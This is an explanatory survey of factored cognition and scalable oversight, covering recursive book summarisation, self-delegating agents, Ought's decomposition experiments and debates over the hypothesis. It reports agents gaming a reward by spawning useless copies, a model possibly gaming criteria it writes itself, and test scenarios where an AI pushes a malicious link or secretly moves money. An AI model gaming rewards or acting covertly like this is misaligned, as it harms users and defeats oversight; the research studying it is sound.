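A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries of 10 to 13 neighbouring passages into one text, which the model summarised again. This continued until one summary remained, usually three levels above the passages. The same model worked at every level. Because the program did all the splitting, the model had to learn only how to answer subquestions and combine the answers.

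Human labellers wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model. A reward model learned from their choices, and the summarising model was then trained to score well on it. The labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries, so each task took them less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

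For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. Each reader wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries and the other reader's summary from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. The ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any single level of the tree.

Labellers complained most often that the model confused characters and credited one with another's actions. It also missed what a book was about. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, for example, never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries were more like lists of events than stories.

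Some of these faults came from dividing the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but only the wider chapter makes that clear, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. It made this mistake even though it could see summaries of earlier passages, so its contexts were less isolated than those in Ought's design. Other losses are harder to prevent. For example, resentment between two characters may build up through details that are each too small to include in a chapter summary, so the pattern is lost before anyone can notice it.

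A small side experiment suggests that answerers also do worse when they don't know what the summary is for. Wu and colleagues tried to answer 100 questions about books and films from the final summaries, and judged that ordinary summaries contained the correct answer to 10. When they gave the model the question at every point in the tree, the number rose to 29. This takes a lot of compute, because the whole tree has to run again for each question.

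The tree did make errors easier to find, because a reader who doubted a fact in the final summary could often trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage. Wu's team never distilled the tree into a model that summarises a book in one go, which would have needed a much larger context window. Their study therefore tests whether people can train a model by judging small parts of a task, but not whether a new model can learn to give the combined answers directly. The evidence on the first question is encouraging, since a model trained only on the opening part of the tree, up to the first summary of summaries, did about as well on whole books as one trained on all levels.

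### Agents that learn to delegate

Few questions can be split by a program as mechanically as a book can, so later work has also tried to train models to do the splitting. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) proposed training a very capable model to break tasks into subtasks that people can still guide. According to the project's page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, the model has to make the recombined answer as accurate as possible while keeping each subtask simple enough for a weaker model to carry out. The plan depends on what Mai and colleagues call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis, which is that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned with what people want, the complete solution will be too. They wrote that researchers need to measure whether this is true. A report on eye surgery would be a counterexample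 if its sentences were all accurate but its sources were one-sided.

Other researchers wanted agents that could handle longer jobs. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a language model that can launch a copy of itself with a fresh context and a written goal. The copy can launch further copies. All of them share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so one model learns to divide work, do it and combine the results. Each agent in the tree earns

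reward = own success + λ × average success of its direct children

where λ sets the size of a bonus for good delegation. With λ at 0.4, an agent that completes its task while one of its two children fails earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The researchers used the bonus only where the untrained model delegated too little.

They also tried a bonus for the number of successful children instead of the average. Agents then launched many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and their success at the actual task collapsed after about 40 training steps.

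With the better reward, delegation helped a lot. In a crafting game modelled on *Minecraft*, making one item first requires making others. After training only on medium tasks, recursive agents solved 88% of the hard ones, against 20% for a single agent whose context could hold the whole task. On 50 research questions that needed chains of web searches, the recursive agent got 40% right and the single agent 24%. The recursive agent took about 18 times as long on the questions both could answer, because most of the searches had to wait for earlier ones.

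Rewarding each agent for its own subtask worked better than rewarding every agent for the root agent's result, with success rates of 89% and 79% respectively in the crafting game. This fits the earlier finding in mathematics that feedback on individual steps shows a model where it went wrong.

Unlike models trained by iterated amplification, these agents keep delegating after training, so people can still inspect the tree. But Gandhi and colleagues aimed to make agents more capable, and no person judges the work inside the tree. In several other recent systems, only part of this process is trained. Kimi K2.5's developers, for example, trained the agent that hands out work but kept its helpers fixed at an older version of the model.

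### Criteria written before the work starts

Rewarding every agent for its own subtask requires a way to tell whether the subtask succeeded. In the crafting game, a program can check whether the item exists. The research questions came with correct answers, but their subtasks did not. While answering a question about a legend, an agent might ask a copy to find out which adviser at a fifteenth-century court forgave a prince. The agent has just invented this subtask, so no dataset contains the answer. Another attempt at the same root question may produce different subtasks, leaving no other answer to compare with this one. The final result is a poor substitute, because a tree can fail despite good work on one subtask or succeed despite bad work on another. Gandhi's team had a second language model judge such subtasks, but this takes a lot of computation in large trees and only determines whether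 each subtask succeeded.

Five months later, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, introduced SERA, a method in which the parent agent writes a marking scheme for each subtask. Suppose a parent asks a child to report the complications found in the latest trial of laser eye surgery. The parent might give a weight of 0.5 to stating a rate for each complication, 0.3 to stating how long the trial followed its patients, and 0.2 to naming the trial. A child that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and misses the third scores 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. A child that doesn't complete the subtask at all scores zero.

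The criteria are final before the child starts, so the parent cannot adjust them to suit what the child delivers. A separate run of the same model then scores the result.

The model also has to learn to write good criteria. Lyu and colleagues argue that rewarding it when the root task succeeds would inflate the scores, though this would be the easiest way to teach it. The root result doesn't show whether the criteria separated good work from bad, so training would reinforce lax criteria in a successful tree as strongly as strict ones. Training also teaches the same weights to do subtasks in ways that score well on those criteria, so the two skills can adapt to each other until every child gets high marks without doing better work.

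SERA therefore brings in an outside check for this part of the training. The system runs the same subtask several times from the same starting point, and a program or another language model marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For every pair of one success and one failure, the criteria incur a penalty of

max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure)

The penalty is zero once the success outscores the failure by at least the margin δ. Criteria that give everything full marks incur a penalty of δ on every pair, which removes the advantage of leniency.

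The method adds a separate reward for useful splitting. When the root task succeeds, each act of delegation earns credit for the share of the tree's undivided subtasks that lie beneath it. Lyu's team compared versions of the method on the crafting game and on a text game in which agents must coordinate in a shared world:

| How agents earn rewards inside the tree | Crafting game | Shared-world game |
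|---|---|---|
| Outside check of each subtask (Gandhi and colleagues) | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Own criteria, without training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Own criteria, with training in writing them | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Own trained criteria and a reward for splitting | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Criteria from an untrained writer helped in only one of the two games, but training the writer improved results in both. The reward for splitting helped only in the shared world, where subtasks depend more on one another. In that world, the full method also needed only about 36,000 calls to the external model for judging, instead of 148,000.

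Some outside judging was still essential. When the researchers also rewarded criteria for spreading out the scores of different attempts, success in the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. Criteria can spread scores widely by distinguishing between attempts that are equally bad.

These experiments used one small model in two artificial games where a program could check the final result. Lyu's team acknowledge that a model could still game criteria it both writes and applies. They leave for future work the tasks whose final results nobody can verify exactly, which are the ones Christiano and Ought originally wanted to decompose.

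### Errors that pass from one cycle to the next

Iterated amplification trains a model on answers assembled from its own earlier answers, so its mistakes can enter its training data. If the model in the addition example had learned that 1 + 6 is 8, the person would combine 11 and 8 and save 19 instead of 18 as the answer to 4 + 7 + 1 + 6. The next cycle would use 19 as half of a longer sum. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano named errors that amplification makes worse as one of the obstacles that might "totally kill" the approach. Leike's team called it an important open question whether errors accumulate in recursive reward modelling.

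One reply is that the mistakes need not last. In the 2018 experiments, the system used each training example about ten times, then discarded it and made new ones with the current model. Once the model gets 1 + 6 right, new examples will contain 18 instead of 19. Corrections can spread upwards because the answers at the bottom come from the person or a direct look-up. The system still lost some accuracy at each level, since a combined answer needs several correct parts and the model copied the combined answers imperfectly, but the losses were small enough for it to learn all five puzzles.

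Whoever combines the answers can also check them. When subanswers contradicted each other, the program that stood in for the human returned a question mark instead of a guess. Leike and colleagues suggested using groups of agents, with some trained to look for and counteract mistakes. They argued that if such measures keep errors within bounds at every step, one could reason about the series of agents as in a proof by induction, where the user can vouch for the first agent and each trustworthy agent helps to train a trustworthy successor.

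Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that training can make progress as long as several copies working together do somewhat better than one copy alone. This requirement is modest, but a model can improve on average while one particular kind of mistake gets worse.

Errors built up in book summaries as well as in puzzles. Wu and colleagues reported that mistakes at lower levels compounded each time the model combined summaries. The feedback also got worse, because labellers agreed with each other less when they worked from incoherent summaries. The largest model got worse with further training on the full tree, and they could not explain why. More training on the original passages, however, generally improved the summaries one level up. The researchers thought it might also have helped to let labellers consult the book when the lower summaries were confusing, but their models' short context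 windows made that impractical.

All these remedies require someone in the process who can recognise the mistake. If the person splitting questions about eye surgery never thinks to ask about long-term complications, the model will learn to leave them out. New training examples would repeat the omission, and a search for contradictions would find none.

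## Whether every hard question can be divided

A fixed rule was enough to split the 2018 puzzles and the books that Wu's team summarised, but most hard questions have no such rule. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can divide these questions without one.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that people can split any question into parts, and keep splitting those parts, until each one is a short task for someone who sees only that part and any material supplied with it. The weak form is that they can do this for enough questions, where "enough" depends on the use. Helping with medical decisions requires fewer questions to be divisible than training a superhuman system on the results.

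Ought (2018) asked whether factored cognition can do essentially every important task that one person could do over a long time, which is a demanding version of the weak form. It also asked whether large enough trees could reach almost unlimited capability, which is closer to the strong form.

Either form of the hypothesis can mean that a suitable tree of subquestions exists, or that people who each work for 15 minutes can find it. The best-known argument for the hypothesis supports only the claim that the tree exists.

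### Running a program and finding one

People in workspaces can carry out any algorithm. Ought showed this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs by applying a fixed list of small rules. One rule might be to return an expression if it is a number, and another might be to work out both halves of a sum and add them. A person can apply one rule in a few minutes and send the halves of a sum on as subquestions.

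Ought conceded that this leaves a gap. When factored cognition fails on a problem, it is always because people doing short tasks couldn't come up with the right program, even though the workspaces could have run it.

The gap also matters for safety. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute, imagined good people who each operate one element of a computer. Their goodness doesn't affect what the program does, because none of them understands it. If a hard question can only be answered by a tree in which people run a program they don't understand, their approval of each step is worth very little. A useful tree has to consist of questions that the people answering them understand, and the argument from interpreters doesn't show that such a tree exists.

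Ought hoped to close the gap by having people first ask how to split a problem. They can spend a large budget on that question, and their helpers can in turn ask how to look for good approaches. This works well when an approach is easier to choose than to apply. For example, a doctor can quickly list what to compare before eye surgery, even if the comparisons take weeks. For a problem that nobody has solved, finding an approach may take most of the effort.

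### Four test questions

Arithmetic is easy to split into parts. To multiply 12 by 17, one person works out 10 × 17 = 170, another works out 2 × 17 = 34, and a third adds the results to get 204. The same rule works for numbers of any length, and no one needs context beyond their own part. But because the rule is known in advance, success at arithmetic doesn't show whether people can find such a rule themselves.

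A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from others that are easier to guess. Ought suggested combining upper and lower bounds for each component. Suppose the root question is how many people have laser eye surgery in some country each year. In this invented example, one person estimates that there are 200 to 500 surgeons, another that each treats 5 to 20 patients a week, and a third that they work 40 to 48 weeks a year. The answer is then between 40,000 and 480,000. No rule produces this split, but most people could find it or another good one within minutes. However, if the second person counts eyes instead of patients, the total could be double what it should be, and nobody else would notice because each person sees only their own part. Wording the subquestion more carefully would prevent this.

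Ought thought an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook would be particularly hard. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier exercises and learned which ideas tend to work, but the people in the workspaces have not read the book and have only 15 minutes each.

Rafael Harth, who examined the hypothesis in a series of essays, gave a suitable exercise from a book on linear algebra. An operator T turns each list of seven numbers, called a vector, into another one. T² means applying T twice, and I leaves every vector as it is. The task is to prove that T² + T + I is never nilpotent, meaning that no number of repetitions will turn every vector into zeros. Because seven is odd, a theorem in the book guarantees a non-zero vector that T merely multiplies by some number λ. T² + T + I then multiplies the same vector by

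λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾

This is at least ¾, so the vector never becomes zero however often one repeats the operation.

Someone with school algebra can check the equation without knowing what an operator is, and someone else can look up the theorem. So a small, good tree exists. But it starts from a question about vectors that T only scales, which a newcomer has no reason to ask. A reader of the book would ask it because of the earlier chapters.

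Ought suggested replacing the reader's experience with a huge linked record of what the relevant statements in the textbook mean. People could then ask whether one statement follows from another. Stuhlmüller admitted that it was unclear how to build such a record. The plan resembles early AI research that tried and failed to write knowledge down explicitly. Ought's main advantage over that research was that it could use extremely wasteful methods, since a trained model would eventually replace the tree.

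Yudkowsky posed a harder problem of the same kind. Many copies of a person who knows only arithmetic have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Each copy lives for one day and can learn algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains the method well enough to use it in a design. Christiano had described a similar problem in 2016, in which people who have never seen calculus each have one day to help write a textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them would ever understand the theory, but together they would have to explain it correctly.

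Sudden insight seems even harder to divide. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses a puzzle that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan solved as soon as he heard it. (HCH is Christiano's name for the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves.) The puzzle is to find x and n when the houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction nested within fractions, that solved every problem of this kind.

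A tree can answer the original puzzle without that flash of insight. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 people can each try one value of n, and one of them will find n = 288 and x = 204. They would not discover Ramanujan's general solution this way. Trying every candidate works when people can list them all and recognise the right one.

Harth's essay *Intuition* argues that all thinking rests on steps whose workings people can't observe, such as a chess player's sense that a position is promising. Experts build these abilities over years of experience, which short tasks can't replace. A tree of subtasks could start with experts, but it couldn't add much to their skills.

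Judging the tone of a whole document is hard to divide among people who each see only part of it. A reference letter might praise a surgeon's punctuality, tidy notes and pleasant manner but never mention the operations. Every sentence is favourable, yet an experienced reader would take the letter as a warning. Strangers who each judge one sentence will miss this. They would catch it if someone asked what such letters usually mention, but that person must already suspect that something is missing.

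A 600-page inquiry report, unlike a letter, is too long for one person to read in full. If it gradually shifts the blame onto one nurse, each passage may look neutral on its own. The book summaries lost patterns like this. Ought considered breaking language understanding into much smaller tasks, for instance by building up the meaning of a sentence from every pair of phrases in it. It conceded that finding the right way to do this is considerably harder than reading the sentence.

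In 2016 Christiano gave an artificial example of a question that no tree can answer. Suppose a person hears a string of ones and zeros, at one digit per second, and then replies with a one or a zero. The replies follow no pattern, so the only way to learn the reply to a string is to read the whole string to the person. A person can hear only 900 digits in 15 minutes, so no number of 15-minute workspaces is enough to find the reply to a string of 901. The argument from interpreters doesn't help because nobody has a program that produces the replies.

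The strong form is false if taken literally. Christiano thought this would be harmless if the replies were random, but not if they held knowledge that people need, such as how to make accurate predictions. A sense of tone that forms only over hundreds of pages may be a real example.

### What organisations suggest

A few contrived exceptions do not refute the weak form, so its critics point to ordinary work. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 post, AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing intellectual problems, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know this.

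Wentworth's main examples were pairs of people in which one has the need and the other has the knowledge. A business owner knows what a contract is for, and a lawyer knows how to write it. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the pair would, and expected the same advantage for a designer who can code over a designer working with a programmer. Companies have had a strong incentive to solve the problem of combining what two such people know, but Wentworth saw no good general solution. Wentworth also cited a relay in which programmers took short turns at a problem and made little cumulative progress.

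Information can fail to reach people even when nobody is hiding it. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, describes a car dealership where the salespeople don't know which cars the marketing staff are advertising. The two groups sit apart and rarely talk. The essay also suggests that econometricians already have good methods for some hard problems in biological data, but a biologist might never think to ask them.

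These examples show that dividing work has drawbacks, but not that divided work fails, since business owners do get usable contracts from lawyers. One commenter objected that the value of start-ups rises roughly in line with their number of employees. Wentworth replied that a hundred people obviously get more done than one. Factored cognition depends on whether they can do so without anyone taking on a large piece.

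Wentworth also argued that it is not enough for many problems to be divisible, because research on how to make AI do what people intend could fail if even one part cannot be divided without missing something crucial. This argument is most convincing when the whole result depends on every part, as in a proof. A comparison of ten factors in eye surgery might still be sound despite one bad answer. If a part needs a week of one person's undivided attention, the tree could include a week-long subtask, although that person's reasoning would be harder to check.

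Another participant in the discussion explained how such parts arise, drawing on experience with systems that combine lasers, chips and software. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with the laser was to use a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared when someone reconsidered what the user needed. Ten people could design such a system if they kept explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

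The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that organisations are a poor guide to how copies of one person would work together. Economists attribute most of the inefficiency in firms to people wanting different things. Copies share the same aims, and their labour is almost free.

Wentworth answered that even people with the same goal have to work out which contributions helped and by how much, a problem known as credit assignment. Wentworth had seen plenty of coordination problems even at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating rules, until each agreed to pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. Everyone could then see from the price what a risk cost the others, which they had struggled to work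 out by talking.

Wei Dai accepted that working out such costs takes effort, but thought a tree with unlimited free labour might manage it. Wei Dai was also sceptical of these trees, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence. Shared aims would remove office politics, but the salespeople would still need to find out which cars were in the advertisement.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also pointed out that an organisation has to teach its working methods to every member, whereas one model can fill every workspace and needs to learn them only once. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if the proposal depended on it, testing it with people should be a high priority.

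Shah also thought that small trials with people reveal little about the trees in the proposal. If each of 100 rounds of amplification doubles the tree, the final model stands in for about 10³⁰ workers. Ought also planned to save effort on routine steps, such as going through a list, by having the system repeat a recorded action when a workspace exactly matches an earlier one. A trial with a few dozen strangers lacks both the huge tree and the stored work.

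Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any scheme by supposing it behaves differently at an enormous size. Shah's point is a good reason not to treat a failed trial as decisive, but it doesn't show that a larger tree would succeed.

### Harth's formal version

Harth tried to state the hypothesis precisely enough to analyse. Every statement s has a difficulty d(s), a number measuring how hard s is for a given person to verify. An explanation of s is a list containing statements s₁, …, sₙ and the statement "s₁, …, sₙ together imply s". Anyone who doubts s must therefore doubt something on the list. Each item can have its own explanation, which produces a tree.

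If c is the greatest difficulty a person can cope with, one version of the hypothesis is that for every question

there is a tree for the correct answer in which d(s) ≤ c for every statement at the bottom.

This version suits debate, in which one AI system defends an answer, another picks the statement to challenge at each step, and a person judges only the last statement. Harth assumes that the defender can find the easy tree. In factored cognition, people have to find a tree before they know the answer.

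An easy tree can exist even if no one is likely to find it. Suppose a question has a million possible explanations, only one of them simple, and a person can look at 100 at random. Their chance of finding the simple one is 1 in 10,000.

People don't search at random, of course. The better they understand a problem, the better their questions become. Harth modelled this by assuming that each answered subquestion increases the asker's understanding by a fixed fraction r. Someone who starts with an understanding of 1 and asks t subquestions ends up with

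(1 + r)ᵗ

If r is 0.1, a person who asks 20 subquestions in one workspace reaches about 6.7. Someone who thinks alone for years might gain only a thousandth as much from each question but work through 100,000 of them, reaching about 22,000. So past some level of difficulty, the person in the workspace can't finish even if every helper answers perfectly.

Harth blamed this partly on the lack of time to alternate between asking and answering, and partly on the need for helpers to put everything they had learned into a message. Asking a helper how to split the problem is difficult for the same reason, because the best next question depends on what the asker has understood so far, which is hard to explain to a stranger.

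The ceiling in this model depends on r staying fixed. If a deeper tree gave such good answers that a single one could transform the asker's understanding, r would grow with the tree and the ceiling might disappear. Harth also ruled out brute force, such as trying every possible way of splitting a question, because a trained model could not imitate so large a computation. Shah was not convinced by this. Shah expected that with a billion or more workers, the reasoning would look nothing like one person's, and methods closer to brute force would become much more practical.

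### What would count against each form

The strong form is false if there is even one question that a person can answer but no tree of short tasks can. Christiano's string of 901 digits provides one, if "any question" is taken literally. It is much harder to be sure that a natural question can't be divided, because a failed attempt may mean only that the people who tried didn't find the right tree.

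A test therefore needs to specify how long each person has and what they know at the start. Harth specified both in predicting, with 85% confidence, that Ought would not manage to have people solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if none of them knew the material and each had at most 30 minutes. A success would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. A single failure would be weak evidence against it, but the evidence would be much stronger if results stopped improving as researchers added people, reused more work and put more effort into planning how to divide the problem.

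Testing the weak form also requires a list of questions that matter. Ought proposed puzzles that people tend to solve after a night's sleep, textbook exercises, checking politicians' claims, personal questions such as where to go on holiday, and deciding what to work on next. The weak form would be doubtful if, on most of these, results levelled off well below what one person achieves by working for a long time, or if the same indivisible part kept appearing in the questions people most need answered. In the MIRI exchange, Christiano suggested settling his disagreement with Yudkowsky by finding and trying simple tasks on which their expectations differed.

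## Experiments in which people answered isolated parts

Ought began trying such tasks with people in 2018, using puzzles and reading questions that take one person between five and 90 minutes. Tasks this small are a sensible place to start because a group that can't answer them piece by piece is unlikely to manage a question that takes one person a month.

### Ten minutes at a puzzle

In Ought's relay, a player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left, and the next player continued from their notes and code. Players kept the notes in a shared Google document and the code in a shared editor. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that each require a mathematical idea and a short working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers.

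Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and solved four of 40 problems, in 281 attempts that took about 47 hours in total.

The players spread their turns thinly across the 40 problems, which makes the result sound worse than it was. The average problem got about seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 problems got fewer than five turns. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. Many relays therefore stopped before one person would have finished, and a relay also loses time whenever a new player has to catch up. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either. Ought therefore did not attribute the failures to the division of labour. It never carefully compared the relays with people working alone.

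In the relays, each new player had to read the problem and everything that earlier players had tried, and when the notes ran to ten pages, reading them could use up the whole turn. Players got furthest when someone had left them a next step that made sense by itself. On one problem about prime numbers, for instance, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. People usually took several turns to learn to set up the next player's work instead of getting as far as they could themselves.

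Players also inherited mistakes from strangers. The longest relay had 41 players and made real progress, but one wrong line of code was still there at the end. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and nobody had time for both. Writing tests for separate parts of the program seemed to help, since later players could run a test instead of trusting code they hadn't read.

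The relay only partly isolated its players, because everyone could see the whole problem. In the same months, Ought tried something closer to its original design, using software that gave each question its own workspace. It held seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, and they usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

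A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. It also added participants called oracles, who knew the full background and answered the routine subquestions. The others could then focus on the subquestions that would reveal most about whether decomposition works.

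Ought described all these trials as exploratory. Its tentative verdict was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### Claims about film reviews

In January 2020, Ought published an experiment that isolated participants much more strictly. It tested factored evaluation, so the participants judged arguments that someone else had already divided into parts.

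An expert, in practice a member of Ought's staff, read a review by the American film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree, which lays out an argument as a main claim, the subclaims that support it and the evidence for each, in this case short quotations from the review. Experts built supporting trees for false claims too. A second expert read the review and added quotations that undermined steps in the argument.

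The judges had not read the review and saw each step on its own. At the top of the tree, a judge assumed that the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim then was. Lower down, a judge saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

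The analysis covers 2,722 judgements across 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Ought tested each claim at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. Depth 2 put subclaims between the quotations and the main claim, which gave an average of 4.2 steps to judge.

Ought used a rule with two settings, a percentile and a threshold, to turn several judges' estimates into a pass or a fail. A step passed if the chosen percentile of the estimates exceeded the threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails with a threshold of 23%.

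| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim only) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotations) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims it sorted correctly. Ought cared most about precision because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one.

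These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the judgements. It chose them separately for each depth, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. The judges at depth 0, for example, knew nothing about the film, gave a median estimate of 50% to true and false claims alike, and guessed right on only 20 of 51 claims when they had to choose. The fitted rule still reached perfect precision there by accepting just two claims, which happened to be true. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the 0.69 at depth 2 means that nine more of the 49 trees were sorted correctly.

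Other settings did worse on the same judgements. At depth 2, taking the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave an accuracy of 0.59. Taking the median with a threshold of 75% gave 0.55, and the method then accepted only a quarter of the true claims.

The best setting at depth 2 used the first percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave. A single judge who found a step very implausible could therefore cause the whole tree to be rejected. This probably worked because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. They also disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on which estimate the rule used.

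The gap between depths 1 and 2 matters most for factored cognition, because a depth-1 tree has only one step, so nobody has to combine separate judgements. With so few trees, 0.65 and 0.69 are too close to tell apart. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text than those at depth 1. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people can judge a claim better with quotations in front of them, but hardly any that dividing the argument further helps.

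Ought also looked at individual mistakes. One false claim was, in simplified form, that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film one about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these will picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and anyone who read the whole review could work this out, for example because one of the characters is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters of quotation. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full review, then in cases like this

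P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The judges weren't careless. On the evidence they had, the claim really was likely, and they could not know what the quotations left out.

In another tree, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the judges missed the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out either, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the review contains no sentence stating that evidence is missing.

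Gaps like this were common. With a 25th-percentile rule and a 50% threshold, Ought accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. It also rejected 12 true claims. For six of those the evidence was indirect, as when a reviewer shows that a film is good by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, but no single sentence is persuasive by itself. Ought suggested letting rebuttals make their own claims and building larger trees, but had not tried either.

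The choice of claims also limits the results, because the staff who wrote them knew the experiment's purpose and had instructions to pick claims that suited two-level trees. Many judges also worked on more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded judgements from people who said they had seen too much.

### A model that passes its doubts to people

People split up the questions in Ought's experiments, but Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, to do this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The model split each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. A person had to answer any subtask where the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. It produced about nine subtasks per question on average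 and passed a fifth of them to people.

The researchers hoped that people would be most useful where the model was unsure, so they tried the method on the questions from eight existing collections on which the model had been least confident. Their results cover 122 questions. The table gives the number answered correctly by a majority of people working alone, by the model alone, and by the two together under delegation. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Xu and colleagues report.

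| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading comprehension | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on fact search and 25 points on reading comprehension. This is weak evidence, because the gains amount to only two questions in fact search and four in reading.

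The reading result is also weak evidence about people answering subquestions, because the model passed them only 0.5% of the reading subtasks. Delegation did no better than the model alone. Fact search is a fairer example, because people handled almost half of the subtasks. A typical question was which politician took office in the year when two other events happened. Someone can look up the date of each event separately, without knowing why it is needed.

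Delegation did badly on graduate-level science, where most questions required people to weigh several technical constraints together. On some questions, the model had high confidence in every subtask, delegated none of them to people, and still got the final answer wrong. The number of correct answers fell from six to one, but a flaw in the materials may exaggerate this drop. The right option always came first in this collection, and people chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% in other multiple-choice collections.

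The clearest failure was in spotting deception. Each question presented a conversation or a record of an AI assistant at work, and people had to judge whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. People working alone got nine of the 17 questions right, but with delegation every answer was wrong. Xu and colleagues describe this as no change in their introduction, although their detailed results show the drop.

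The cause was how the model divided the questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, which plants make good groundcover and how to keep cats away. Someone could have answered all ten perfectly without learning anything about the tutor. In another case, an assistant secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and checks on payments. It answered them all with high confidence, but none addressed whether the assistant was doing anything wrong.

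When the model divided the original question, its subtasks covered what the conversation was about but left out whether the assistant was deceiving anyone. Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests that many of the final answers didn't address the question.

The participants could see the original question, but this didn't prevent wrong answers. They could fill in subtasks or correct the model's entries, and then the model wrote the conclusion. The confidence threshold didn't help either, because on deception questions the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The model also left out crucial steps in some logic puzzles. For example, it translated each person's statement into formal logic but didn't create a subtask for working out which statements could be true together.

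Without the deception questions, delegation got 36 of 105 right, people alone got 34, and the model alone got 32. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The participants were members of the public recruited through an online site, and experts might have done much better on the science questions.

### When the parts arrive already answered

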